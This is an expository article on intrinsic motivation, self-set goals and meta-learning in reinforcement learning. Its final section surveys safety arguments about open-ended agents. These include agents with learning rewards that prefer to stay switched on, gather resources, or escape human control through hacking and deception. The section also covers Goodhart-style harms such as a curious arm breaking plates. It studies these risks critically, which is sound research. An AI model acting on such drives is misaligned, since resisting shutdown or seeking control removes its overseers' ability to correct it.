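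MAGELLAN instead trains a language model to estimate the agent's chance of success at any goal from the text of the goal. It starts from the same small model that plays the game, Flan-T5 with 248 million parameters, but trains a separate set of added weights. It learns from the results of the last 5,000 attempts, and the program saves earlier versions of it. The estimated progress on a goal is the difference between the newest version's estimate and that of the oldest one saved:

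$$\text{ALP}(g) = \left|\, C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{earlier}}(g) \,\right|$$

Suppose the agent has recently begun to succeed at growing lions. The estimator raises its figure for lions and, because it represents similar goals in similar ways, also raises its figure for bobcats, perhaps from 0.10 to 0.35. The selector then treats bobcats as a goal with progress of 0.25, even if the agent has never tried to grow one. The formula measures past progress, which the selector uses as a guide to future progress.

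In 500,000 attempts, with eight runs per method, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help to reach a 90% success rate in every category of goal. Agents that chose goals uniformly, or kept a separate record for each goal, never mastered all of them. On goals the agent had not trained on, MAGELLAN's estimates of its success rate were off by 0.11 on average, against 0.53 for separate records, which put the success rate for any new goal at zero. To work well, the estimator had to change how the language model represented goals. When the researchers kept the original representation fixed, the agent got no further than growing plants.

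A selector that received the categories from the designers learned faster still. One category held all the impossible goals, so the selector could quickly learn to ignore them, whereas MAGELLAN had to find the possible ones by trying goals at random. In the full set of about 20 million goals, 92% are impossible. Gaven and colleagues reduced that share for the experiment, partly because random exploration would have taken too long to find any goal on which the agent was making progress.

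### How people choose goals

The difficulty is general, because success rates stay at zero until the first success, and a selector that looks for changes in them has no signal before then. *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, by Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, suggests that people use another signal, latent learning progress. Someone trying to open a combination lock fails on every attempt but the last, yet each failure brings them closer to the answer by ruling out one combination.

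The researchers asked 175 undergraduates to play an online game in which they learned to make six potions. In each of 144 trials, a participant picked a potion, added two or four ingredients in some order, and found out only whether the recipe was right. Successful potions earned no money or other outside reward. With four ingredients to choose from, a two-step potion has 12 possible recipes and a four-step potion has 24. The researchers measured "latent learning progress" on each potion as the share of its possible recipes that a participant had not yet tried. This measure fell to 0 once the participant found the right recipe. After six different failures on a two-step potion, latent learning progress is 0.5, while ordinary learning progress is still 0.

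The researchers then fitted several models of how participants chose potions. A model that combined past performance with the share of untried recipes best fit about 63% of participants, and a version that added a preference for potions with related recipes best fit another 22%. The model that used performance and ordinary learning progress best fit only 12%. On average, participants preferred potions that they usually got wrong but were close to working out. They also chose each four-step potion in 19% of trials, compared with 15% for each two-step potion.

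Eight participants instead kept returning to a few potions they could already make. They succeeded in 67% of trials when they chose the potion, but in only 46% of the trials in a final test, when the experimenters chose it. This is the habit that worried Gershman. The group is too small for firm conclusions.

The result suggests a way to help a selector before the agent's first success, but the formula does not transfer easily to robots. The game had a known number of recipes and gave reliable feedback, so every failure eliminated exactly one possibility. A robot arm reaching for a joystick has no such list of movements to eliminate. Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that artificial agents would need a more general definition. They also note that participants chose goals from a fixed menu, whereas people often invent their own.

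### Evolving the goals themselves

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026, *Habitats*) describe a Google DeepMind system that replaces a fixed menu of goals with short Python programs, each of which computes a reward from what happens in a simulated environment. Language models write the programs, and the system trains a separate policy on each one. It then scores every policy under every reward, which shows whether a policy trained for one goal is also good at another.

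A reward and its policy survive to the next generation only if, on that reward, the policy outscores a random policy and no other policy in the population outscores it. Suppose three policies move blocks around a table and receive these scores.

| Policy | Tower reward | Row reward | Even-row reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to build a tower | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained to make a row | 1 | 6 | 2 |
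| Trained to make an evenly spaced row | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Random | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The tower builder and the policy that makes evenly spaced rows both survive. The rule eliminates the plain row maker because the even-row policy beats it at its own task. It also eliminates rewards that are too hard for a new policy to make progress on within its training budget. The rule does not measure learning progress, and surviving policies receive no further training.

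One language model, the Planner, then uses all the scores to choose which surviving rewards to modify or combine, and in what direction. It is instructed to look for something radically different if the policies are good at their own tasks but resemble one another. A second language model, the Mutator, writes the new programs. In a card game with no built-in objective, early rewards were for three cards in ascending order, and later ones were for equal spacing or for patterns made only of prime numbers. In one run, a policy trained on an arithmetic puzzle took over four simpler tasks at once, and the variety of tasks shrank until the Planner and Mutator had produced new ones.

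Bolouri and colleagues measured diversity by comparing policies' scores across all the rewards in a population. The measure is 0 if every policy has the same pattern of scores, and approaches 1 if no two policies do well on the same rewards. Averaged over the card game and three simulated bodies, with three runs in each, the final populations scored 0.38. The score was 0.22 without the Planner, and 0.16 when the language model wrote each reward without seeing earlier survivors as parents. But they measured each method's diversity on its own rewards, so the scores do not show how varied the behaviours would look on a common scale. Outside the card game, the number of distinct behaviours that clearly beat random ones was also modest, averaging seven for the simulated cheetah, three for a one-legged hopper and two for a cart balancing a pole.

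A second experiment compared the variants on the same ten card tasks, which the researchers fixed before evolution began and kept out of the system. After evolution, they drew 15 surviving policies at random, froze them, and trained a new controller to choose which of the 15 should act at each step. They compared it with a policy trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes, counting a tie as half a win. After 5,000 episodes, the controller had a win rate of 47%, slightly below the 48% it achieved with policies evolved without the Planner. After 10,000 episodes, it reached 62%, compared with 53% without the Planner and 47% with independently written rewards.

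Most of these comparisons were close. In the average scores at 10,000 episodes, the controller led on three tasks, tied on five and trailed on two. Several of the unseen tasks resembled goals the system had already evolved, such as sorting cards in ascending order or placing matching cards on either side of a different one. The comparison also leaves out the training needed to build the library, which was 20,000 episodes for each of the 15 policies, or 300,000 in all, not counting the policies that were discarded. The approach therefore saves training only if the same library is reused for many later tasks.

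### How much is self-set?

A critic can object that designers still decide almost everything in these systems. Colas and colleagues largely concede this for existing work. They call an agent autotelic if it selects its own goals, even if engineers have fixed how it represents goals, which ones are valid and how it tests them. Most systems, they say, rely on such fixed goal spaces. Whether a system counts as autotelic can even depend on where one draws the boundary of the agent. Agent57, a program that plays Atari games, automatically chooses how much weight to give intrinsic reward in each game. Its creators treated this mechanism as outside the agent, but Colas and colleagues note that counting it as part of the agent would make Agent57 autotelic without any change to its code.

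The division of labour differs considerably between the three systems.

| Study | Range of goals | Test of success | Choice of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forestier and colleagues | Designers, through the 15 objects the robot tracks | Designers | Robot chooses the object by progress and the target at random |
| Gaven and colleagues | Designers, through a list of 25,000 | Designers | Agent, by estimated progress |
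| Bolouri and colleagues | Language models, within a given environment | Language models, as code | Planner; the policies choose nothing |

For the joystick robot and MAGELLAN, "self-set" means the agent decides what to practise and when, using a rule the designers wrote. This is a smaller achievement than inventing goals, but it replaces knowledge that a designer would otherwise need. The hand-written order for the joystick robot worked about as well as the robot's own choices, but to write it, the researchers had to know in advance which object led to which. MAGELLAN similarly didn't need a list of categories, though it was somewhat slower without one.

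An agent that generates goals from past experience usually stays within the range of what it has already seen. Colas and colleagues describe one exception, IMAGINE, which recombines the words of goals it knows into descriptions of things it has never encountered. Habitats goes further by writing new tests as well as new goals, but it gets many of its ideas from people, because its language models learned from human writing and their prompts suggest objectives. Bolouri and colleagues give most prominence to a cheetah galloping backwards, and the prompt for the cheetah includes running backwards as an example.

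Habitats also separates setting goals from pursuing them. The Planner and Mutator propose rewards but don't act in the environment, and they learn from the results only through what the next prompt contains. Each policy trains on a single reward that it had no part in choosing, so only the system as a whole sets its own goals.

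## The case for rewarding learning only through later task results

An agent that improves will usually earn more task reward later, so some researchers see no reason to reward the improvement separately. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) put forward the broadest version of this view in *Reward is enough*. They hypothesise that learning, perception, language and the other abilities we associate with intelligence can all arise from maximising a single reward, provided the environment is complex enough. A squirrel that only minimises its hunger still has to recognise good nuts, choose where to store them and remember where they are. Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward matters little. For example, an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects would have to recognise pebbles and find its way to beaches. To collect more, it might have to understand tides, persuade people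 to help and even set up a company.

Their argument about learning starts from the limits of built-in knowledge. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions. But an early human might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, might hunt or farm, and might go blind or deaf. No agent has room for all the knowledge these possible lives would require, so it has to learn what its own life requires. An agent that maximises reward will do this because it would otherwise get less reward.

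Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, apply similar reasoning to language models. These models have mostly worked in short episodes and carried little or nothing from one to the next, so what they find out in one conversation can earn them little or no reward in another. Silver and Sutton want agents with a single stream of experience that lasts for months or years. They would also base rewards on measured consequences, such as a student's exam results, rather than on an expert's opinion of the lesson. A tutor rewarded this way could gain from spending an hour finding out what the student doesn't know, even if the student learned nothing in that hour.

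The hypothesis is hard to test. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called it so vague that it was almost meaningless and complained that Silver and colleagues repeated the claim instead of offering specific evidence. Gershman similarly argues that it's reasonable to say all biological intelligence arose from natural selection, but that this does little to explain how intelligence works. The narrower claim about learning is easier to check.

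### A bandit with two levers

In a bandit problem, an agent chooses among slot-machine levers, called arms, whose payouts it doesn't know. Suppose there are two arms, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0, and the experimenter tosses a coin before each run of ten pulls to decide which is which.

A policy that ignores what has happened during the run earns an average total reward of 5, because each pull has an even chance of giving a reward. A better policy stays with the first lever if it gave a reward and switches if it didn't. This policy earns an average of 0.5 from the first pull and 1 from each of the other nine, or 9.5 in all.

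Training can reach the better policy in small steps. Let q be the probability that the policy repeats a choice that has just paid, and also the probability that it switches after a choice that has not. Each pull after the first then pays with probability q, and the expected total is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{total}] = 0.5 + 9q$$

An untrained policy with q at 0.5 has an expected total of 5. Raising q by 0.1 adds 0.9 to that total, so any training method that reinforces higher totals will push q towards 1. The policy comes to learn from its first pull, although the reward contains no term for learning or information.

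This depends on when the experimenter tosses the coin. If the same lever paid in every run, training would produce a policy that always pulled that lever, scored 10 and learned nothing during the run. If the experimenter tossed the coin before every pull, the last result would not help predict the next one, and every value of q would give 5. Task reward favours learning within a run only if something changes between runs and then stays fixed long enough for the agent to use what it finds out.

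### A network that learns with fixed weights

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, applied this principle to a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal memory, or hidden state, at every step.

1. The program draws a task at random from some family, such as bandits with different payouts, and clears the hidden state.
2. The network attempts the task for a fixed number of episodes. At each step it receives the current state, its last action, the resulting reward and a signal that shows whether the episode has ended.
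3. The hidden state carries over between episodes, so what happens in the first can affect what the network does in the second.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the total discounted reward over all the episodes, and the program draws new tasks.

The outer loop changes the weights slowly, over many tasks. The inner loop is the change in the hidden state during one task. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that because rewards from every episode count, the network does best by exploring early, while it still has episodes left to use what it finds. If the outer loop reaches its optimum, the network behaves like a Bayes-optimal policy, according to *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Such a policy strikes the best balance between trying levers and using the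 best one found, given how often each kind of task occurs. The network can then learn a new task from the family without further changing its weights.

Duan and colleagues tested this on bandits whose levers each gave a reward of 1 with a fixed probability, drawn at random for each problem. They compared the network with several hand-designed methods, including the Gittins index, which is optimal in theory for an endless run with discounted rewards. These are some of the average total rewards.

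| Levers | Pulls | Random choice | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network matched the Gittins index on the smaller problems but fell about 5% short on the largest. When the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method's choices, it performed as well as that method. So the network was capable of the better strategy, but training on total reward had not produced it.

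Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, developed nearly the same method and tested whether a network would give up reward to gain information. The network had eleven levers and five pulls. One of the first ten levers gave a reward of 5, and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the lever that gave 5. For instance, a reward of 0.2 meant that the second lever gave 5.

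Pulling the eleventh lever first brings an average reward of 0.55, compared with 1.4 for a random choice among the others. But its reward identifies the lever worth 5, so the agent can collect 5 on each of the remaining four pulls, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the other levers one by one until the good one turns up averages only 11. The trained network pulled the eleventh lever once and then went straight to the one worth 5, while two standard bandit algorithms could not use the clue.

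Wang and colleagues also showed that the network was learning from reward. They froze its weights after training, and it still improved during each new bandit problem. When they trained a network without giving it past rewards as input, it performed at chance level.

These networks learn well only on tasks like those in training. In some problems, the reward probabilities of two levers always added up to 1, so pulling either lever gave the agent information about both. Networks trained on these problems did worse when the levers were independent. Training was also unreliable. In a harder task, the agent had to choose repeatedly between two images, one of which always earned a reward. The best networks chose correctly from the second trial onward, but only 43% of training runs reached that level, even with the best settings. Nobody writes the learning procedure that such a network acquires,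 so the procedure's own objective remains an open question.

### Learning where to start

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, kept ordinary gradient descent as the inner loop and had the outer loop learn only the parameters it starts from. Their method is known as MAML. For each task i, one step of practice changes the starting parameters θ to

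$$\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)$$

where L is the error on the task and α is the size of the step. In reinforcement learning, L is the negative of the total reward. The outer loop then looks for the starting parameters that minimise

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta'_i)$$

This sum includes only the error after practice. To improve θ, the outer loop must compute how a different starting point would have changed the result of the practice step.

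Suppose the robot arm has one adjustable parameter, its wrist angle, and must stack two kinds of block. For the first kind, the ideal angle is 0° and the error is four times the squared distance from it. For the second kind, the ideal angle is 10° and the error is the squared distance from it. With α at 0.1, one step of practice moves the wrist 80% of the way to the ideal for the first kind but only 20% of the way for the second.

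| Starting angle | Total error before practice | Total error after one step | Drop in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 80 | 41.6 | 38.4 |
| 8° | 260 | 12.8 | 247.2 |
| −10° | 800 | 272 | 528 |

An arm that never practised would do best starting at 2°. MAML selects 8°, which is much worse at first, because the arm adjusts quickly to the first kind of block and needs a head start on the second. If the outer loop instead rewarded the drop in error, it would favor −10° over both, because a bad start leaves more room for improvement. MAML avoids this incentive by scoring the result after learning rather than the amount learned. This distinction also matters for measured-improvement rewards.

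In the reinforcement learning version, the agent makes several attempts with its starting parameters, updates those parameters, and then makes new attempts. Only the new attempts count directly towards the outer objective. Finn and colleagues report that this method speeds up learning when tasks vary and works substantially better than starting from a policy pretrained on the tasks in the usual way.

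### Tuning the learning rule

RL² and MAML need a family of tasks, which designers usually have to supply. Silver and colleagues object that an animal's life isn't neatly divided into separate tasks, and they prefer one agent in one complex environment. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) describes a meta-learning method that fits this preference better, because it can adjust the learning rule while an agent learns a single task.

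They let the program tune the discount factor and a second parameter, λ, which sets how far the agent relies on rewards it actually received and how far on its existing estimates of value. The agent first updates its policy on a stretch of experience, using the current settings, η. The program then measures how well the updated policy does on the next stretch and works backwards to find how η affected the result:

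$$\frac{\partial J'}{\partial \eta} = \frac{\partial J'}{\partial \theta'}\,\frac{d\theta'}{d\eta}$$

Here θ′ stands for the updated parameters and J′ for performance on the new experience. The last factor measures how different settings of η would have changed the update, and the one before it measures how that change would have affected performance. Their product gives the direction in which to adjust η.

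The program calculates its score, J′, with fixed reference settings that the designers chose. Otherwise, it might raise the score by changing the discount factor used to calculate it, without improving the policy. In a small test, an agent alternated between states that gave a reward of 0.1 and states that gave random rewards averaging zero. The program learned to set a high discount factor in the first kind of state and a low one in the second, which kept the random rewards from obscuring the useful ones. On 57 Atari games, the method set a record for its time.

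These methods usually measure a setting's effect after only one update, although *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that some later versions do better by measuring it after several. A setting that slows learning at first but improves results after a million updates would still score badly.

Other researchers let the outer loop discover the whole learning rule. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020), the outer loop had to find both what the agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. The researchers didn't even tell the agent to estimate values. They trained the rule only in toy environments, yet it achieved respectable scores on Atari games.

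In a larger successor from Google DeepMind, published in *Nature* as *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) found that their rule outperformed hand-designed ones on Atari games. The rule's predictions picked out features of upcoming events that standard value estimates do not, such as large rewards and how random the agent's choices were about to become. No one had specified in the outer loop that such predictions would be useful for learning. It is less clear which form of meta-learning works best. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had rarely compared them.

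### Language agents that try again

A language agent can use its prompt the way RL² uses its hidden state. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, the agent attempts the same task several times. After each attempt it writes a reflection, which stays in its prompt for the next attempt. Training accounts for rewards across attempts, so a failed first attempt can still be worthwhile if it reveals something that helps the second. On Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Minesweeper and a simulated online shop, these agents did better than agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

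As the bandit example shows, training on separate attempts doesn't reward an agent for gathering information that comes too late to help in the current attempt, because its reward depends only on that attempt and it starts the next one with an empty prompt. Training across repeated attempts lets the agent use that information later, so gathering it can raise the agent's reward without any bonus for exploring or reflecting.

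### Internal rewards that serve the designer's objective

So far the agent's reward and the designer's objective have been the same. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto showed that they sometimes should not be. They separated the designer's measure of success, F, from the internal reward, R, that the agent learns from, and asked which internal reward leads to the most success:

$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,F(h)\mid \text{the agent learns from } R\,\right]$$

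Here h is the agent's whole history, and the average is taken over the environments it may face. An agent with unlimited time and computing power could use F as R. For a limited agent, the best R can differ from F.

Suppose the robot arm can plan only one action ahead, and the designer rewards only finished stacks. When the red block is on the table, neither lifting it nor doing nothing earns an immediate reward, so the arm's planning doesn't favor lifting. If lifting earns a bonus of 0.1, the arm lifts the block, and it can then plan the next action, releasing the block over the blue one, which earns 1. The arm builds more stacks with this bonus than with the designer's reward alone. An arm that planned further ahead wouldn't need the bonus, and a poorly chosen bonus could stop it from stacking, as the grasping reward did in Popov and colleagues' experiment.

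This allows for curiosity in a view that seems to exclude it. A designer can try learning progress as an internal reward and keep it only if the agent achieves more of the designer's objective. Silver and colleagues accept this in a footnote to *Reward is enough*, saying that the internal reward may differ from the design goal as long as it serves that goal. They also suggest that evolution may have worked this way, by giving animals intrinsic rewards that helped them survive and reproduce.

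Searching through possible rewards one at a time is slow, because each requires training an agent. Zeyu Zheng and colleagues (2018) instead used gradients to learn an internal reward, much as Xu and colleagues tuned the discount factor. The agent updates its policy using the task reward plus an internal reward computed by a second network. The program then measures how the updated policy does on task reward alone and adjusts the second network to increase that reward. The equation for meta-gradients still applies, with η now standing for the parameters of the internal reward.

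Silver and Sutton propose a similar arrangement for future assistants. If a user asks to get fitter, a network could combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, and the user's satisfaction would determine how that network changes. They note that the user's feedback can be seen as the overall objective, and the combined measurements as an intrinsic reward that serves it. Gershman's agents, by contrast, choose their own goals using an objective defined in terms of their own expectations, and no outside score corrects it.

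### When the first reward never comes

All of these methods need some successes to learn from. In the two-lever bandit, half of all first pulls are rewarded, so even an untrained policy produces good and bad runs to compare. If the machine instead gave a reward only after one particular sequence of ten left and right pulls, a random policy would find the sequence about once in 1,024 runs. For a sequence of 30 pulls, it would succeed about once in a billion runs. Until the first success, every run scores 0, and the scores give the outer loop no way to rank policies. Popov and colleagues' arm and Burda and colleagues' maze agents failed in this way when they had only the task reward.

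Meta-learning makes the problem worse, because information doesn't increase reward until the agent knows how to use it. In Wang and colleagues' eleven-lever task, an untrained agent earns on average 0.85 less reward from the informative lever than from one of the others chosen at random, so reward initially discourages it from pulling the lever it will later need. The agents still learned to use that lever, but their training objective also included a term that favoured random behaviour, which the researchers gradually reduced to zero. One of the clearest demonstrations that task reward can teach an agent to seek information therefore didn't rely on task reward alone.

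Silver and colleagues reply that agents can learn from more than the reward itself, by estimating values, building models that predict what they will observe, and watching other agents. Value estimates don't help before the first success, because they spread backwards from rewards the agent has received. A predictive model can help, since the arm can learn how blocks move without stacking them. But the arm still needs a way to choose which movements to try, and researchers developed curiosity rewards for this purpose. Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and they grant that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

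Designers often arrange the first successes in some other way. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, gets a reward only at the end of each game. But it plays against itself, so one side wins every game that isn't a draw, and it never has to wait long for a success. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems, began with about 100,000 formal proofs created by people and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

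These remedies require a well-matched opponent or human examples, and the remedy for Popov and colleagues' arm required a known solution. A robot that has to discover a new skill by itself may have none of these. In that case, even a designer who cares only about later task results has good reason to add an internal reward for exploring or learning, at least until the robot starts earning the task reward.

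## The safety case against open-ended, self-directed objectives

An internal reward for exploring can be temporary, but some researchers worry about systems in which learning or self-set goals remain the objective indefinitely. They want developers to limit such systems before deploying them. Their main concern is open-ended AI, which keeps producing new behaviour, designs or discoveries without a fixed end point.

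### No fixed target

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting output number T after seeing the first t outputs. An open-ended system meets two conditions:

$$\text{Novelty: for all } t<T \text{ there is a } T'>T \text{ with } \ell(t,T')>\ell(t,T)$$

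$$\text{Learnability: for all } t<t'<T,\ \ \ell(t',T)<\ell(t,T)$$

Suppose an inspector has seen the first 10 machines that a system designed. Her average prediction error is 0.3 for the 20th design and 0.6 for the 40th, so later designs are harder for her to predict. After she studies 30 designs, her error for the 40th falls to 0.4, so she is learning from them. Television static fails the first condition, that later outputs become harder to predict, because an observer who has learned that every pixel is random has nothing new to discover.

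In *Position*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) adopt this definition and argue that safety tests of an open-ended system go out of date. Suppose the inspector approves the system because the expected harm from its 20th design is 0.02, below her limit of 0.05. After deployment, its 40th design has an expected harm of 0.20. Her approval no longer holds, although nobody has altered the system. With an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, inspectors can at least expect high-scoring behaviour to be more likely than low-scoring behaviour, and they can compare the reward with what the designer intended. Sheth and colleagues argue that an open-ended system has no stable objective that inspectors can use in this way.

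This argument assumes that the objective itself changes and that some of the unpredictable outputs will be harmful, but neither premise follows from the definition. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a failure of alignment. Hughes and colleagues describe AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an open-ended system. It kept finding strategies that surprised expert players, but it was always rewarded for winning. Observers could predict that it would try to win even though they couldn't predict its next move. A system's outputs can therefore be open-ended while its objective stays fixed.

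Existing self-directed systems differ considerably in how easily they can be tested. MAGELLAN chose from a fixed list of 25,000 goals, so a tester could sample them. A learning-progress reward keeps the same formula but favours different behaviour as the agent learns, so a tester would have to predict what the agent will know later. Habitats writes new reward programs in every generation, so there is no complete list to check. The problem affects small systems too, although an untested policy for a simulated cheetah can do little damage.

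Experiments could partly settle how much this unpredictability matters. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, suggest running a system for a fixed time, copying it, and continuing each copy with different random numbers. If the copies still ended up behaving similarly, inspectors could predict more than the safety argument assumes, but if they diverged widely, testing one copy would reveal little about the others.

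### Knowledge, resources and survival

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that an AI system with harmless goals may still be harmful, because almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that protects itself and acquires resources. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) add in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an agent also benefits from improving itself and from gaining more knowledge and control of its surroundings. Researchers call all of these instrumental goals, because an agent pursues them as a means to something else.

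A reward for learning makes knowledge an end in itself. In the eleven-lever task, an agent rewarded only for learning would have a reason to find the lever worth 5 but no reason to keep pulling it. Resources and continued operation are still only means to an end for such an agent, but they affect its reward directly, because it can learn more with more computing power and equipment and can learn nothing once someone has switched it off.

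In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives a mathematical version of the general argument, which shows what a learning reward changes. He treats a situation as a set of outcomes that an agent can bring about with various probabilities, and assumes that an observer knows nothing about which outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose some blocks are in a heap, and a robot arm can stack them in a tower, lay them in a row or leave them alone. If someone switches the arm off, the blocks stay in a heap.

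Each outcome is equally likely to be the one the arm values most. If that is the tower or the row, the arm will choose to stay on. If it is the heap, the arm has no preference, and Tarsney assumes that it chooses at random. The probability that it chooses to stay on is therefore

$$\frac{2}{3}+\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{5}{6}$$

The observer already knows the goal of an arm that is rewarded only for learning. If the arm can learn only while it is on, it will choose to stay on as long as it has something left to learn.

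This conclusion depends on how capable the agent is. It holds for the arm only if the arm can recognise that someone might switch it off, has some way to prevent this, and has an objective that includes what it would learn afterwards. The robot dog on the play mat had no such options. Bengio and colleagues expect the danger to grow with capability, because better hacking and deception would make an agent more likely to escape human control, and other skills, such as designing biological weapons, would let it do more damage if it escaped.

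Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the claim that power is useful for nearly all goals, which much of the case for AI catastrophe rests on. Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim. His result applies most clearly when one option keeps open everything the other does and more. Most real choices close some possibilities and open others, and he proves that no general measure based on such comparisons can rank every pair of options. He thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. These criticisms matter less for knowledge when the designer rewards learning directly, because the prediction that the agent will seek knowledge then doesn't depend on the general claim. They still apply to predictions that it will seek resources and survival.

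In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau compared idealised agents that could control their own inputs, in an environment that could rewrite their code. They argued that an ordinary reward-maximising agent would, under reasonable conditions, behave exactly like one whose only goal was to survive, because it could feed itself maximum reward as long as its code stayed intact. An agent that valued only knowledge would keep investigating the world, since false inputs would teach it nothing about its environment, but the threat of death would make it more cautious. The learning objective looks safer in this comparison, although it doesn't remove the agent's interest in survival.

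Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) proved in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* that their ideal information-gathering agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. This property is useful for a robot near a cliff, but an agent that regarded being switched off as a trap would also avoid being switched off.

Exploration can also be too reckless. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents guaranteed to approach the best possible behaviour in any computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying new things to be sure of missing nothing. They proved that, under an assumption about how dangerous the environment is, the agent is certain to be destroyed or incapacitated. They propose an agent that instead learns from a mentor and aims only to do about as well as the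 mentor.

### Does curiosity fade?

A reward for learning has a safeguard that many other objectives lack, because it runs out when the agent has nothing left to learn about a subject. The standard example of a dangerous goal is a highly capable AI that takes over the planet's resources to make as many paperclips as possible. An agent rewarded for learning progress would get no more reward from paperclips once it could predict everything about making them. This should prevent it from fixating on one subject, as long as it can't renew the reward by forgetting what it knows.

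But the agent would then look for another subject. It would lose interest completely only if it had nothing left to learn anywhere in its environment, as happened to some extent with AdA. This DeepMind agent trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks in a simulated 3D world, and training favoured the tasks it could learn most from. Hughes and colleagues note that its behaviour became less novel after about a month. They attribute the plateau to the limited variety of tasks and the size of the agent's neural network.

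AdA could not obtain more computing power or gain access to places it had not yet studied. A more capable agent with a learning reward might be able to do either, and the plateau would give it a reason to. Fading curiosity is therefore good protection in a closed simulation, where the agent eventually runs out of things to learn, but much weaker protection for an agent on the internet.

### Interesting to learn and good for people

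Suppose the robot arm works in a kitchen. Stacking plates reduces its prediction error from 0.20 to 0.10. Dropping them teaches it how far each kind can fall before breaking and reduces its error from 0.60 to 0.20. Under a learning-progress reward, breaking the plates earns 0.40, four times as much as stacking them. Nothing in the reward formula would prevent this, and the arm doesn't need to be intelligent or have any interest in survival for it to happen.

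The same gap exists in open-ended discovery, because neither novelty nor learnability measures whether a discovery does any good. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, what is interesting depends on the measure of prediction error the observer chooses. They want people to be the main observers, because a system that people can't understand is no longer learnable, and so no longer open-ended, for them. This would rule out an AI that produced endless gibberish, but not one that designed a dangerous virus, since people can understand and learn from the design.

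A system may also neglect human interests without harming anyone. Hughes and colleagues warn that in a domain as broad as mathematics or proteins, an open-ended system may end up pursuing obscure theorems or useless molecules. They suggest using language models to guide the search towards what people find interesting, because these models have learned human preferences from human writing. Sheth and colleagues reply that such a model is only a proxy for human judgment, so its choices may still conflict with human values.

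Bengio and colleagues use Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target, to explain why optimising a flawed proxy more strongly can be harmful. At first, improving the proxy also improves what the designer wants, but beyond some point, further gains on the proxy make the real result worse. A strong system that searches for interesting proteins may reach that point even if a weak one never does. The gap between interesting and good exists at every level of capability, but its consequences can become more serious as the agent improves.

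Ecoffet and colleagues question whether a system must aim at something good to produce it. They distinguish the designer's ideal objective, the explicit incentives that drive the search, and the incentives of the agents the search creates. Evolution favoured survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who use birth control and care about art and justice. Ecoffet and colleagues think much of what is valuable in human life depends on people having outgrown the incentives that shaped them. They suggest that designers of open-ended systems might sometimes want their agents to do the same.

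Sheth and colleagues use evolution as a warning, because people developed drives, such as a taste for sugar, that differ from what evolution rewarded. Ecoffet and colleagues largely agree on the facts but judge them from a different position. People are glad to have outgrown evolution's incentives because they are the agents that resulted. With open-ended AI, people would be in evolution's position, and agents that outgrew their incentives might care about art and justice or might not care about people at all. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that safety could depend on whether the agents developed values similar to human ones or respected people's moral worth. They add that capable agents may be more likely to discover moral truths if these exist independently of opinion, but philosophers disagree about whether they do.

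### Why build open-ended systems?

Not building open-ended systems would be the simplest way to avoid these risks, but Hughes and colleagues argue that it would also rule out AI that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. Such a system would have to make new discoveries, and they doubt it could learn to do this efficiently from a fixed collection of human data. People rarely record the failed attempts and changes of mind that lead to an invention, so the system would have to form hypotheses, test them and learn from the results.

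Even if this is right, it doesn't show that the system needs a learning reward or must choose its own goals. AlphaGo generated its own experience with a fixed reward for winning. But designers have no equally clear score for discovery across all of science, which is why a self-directed objective is tempting. Hughes and colleagues themselves treat solving the safety problems as a minimum requirement for any open-ended system worth building.

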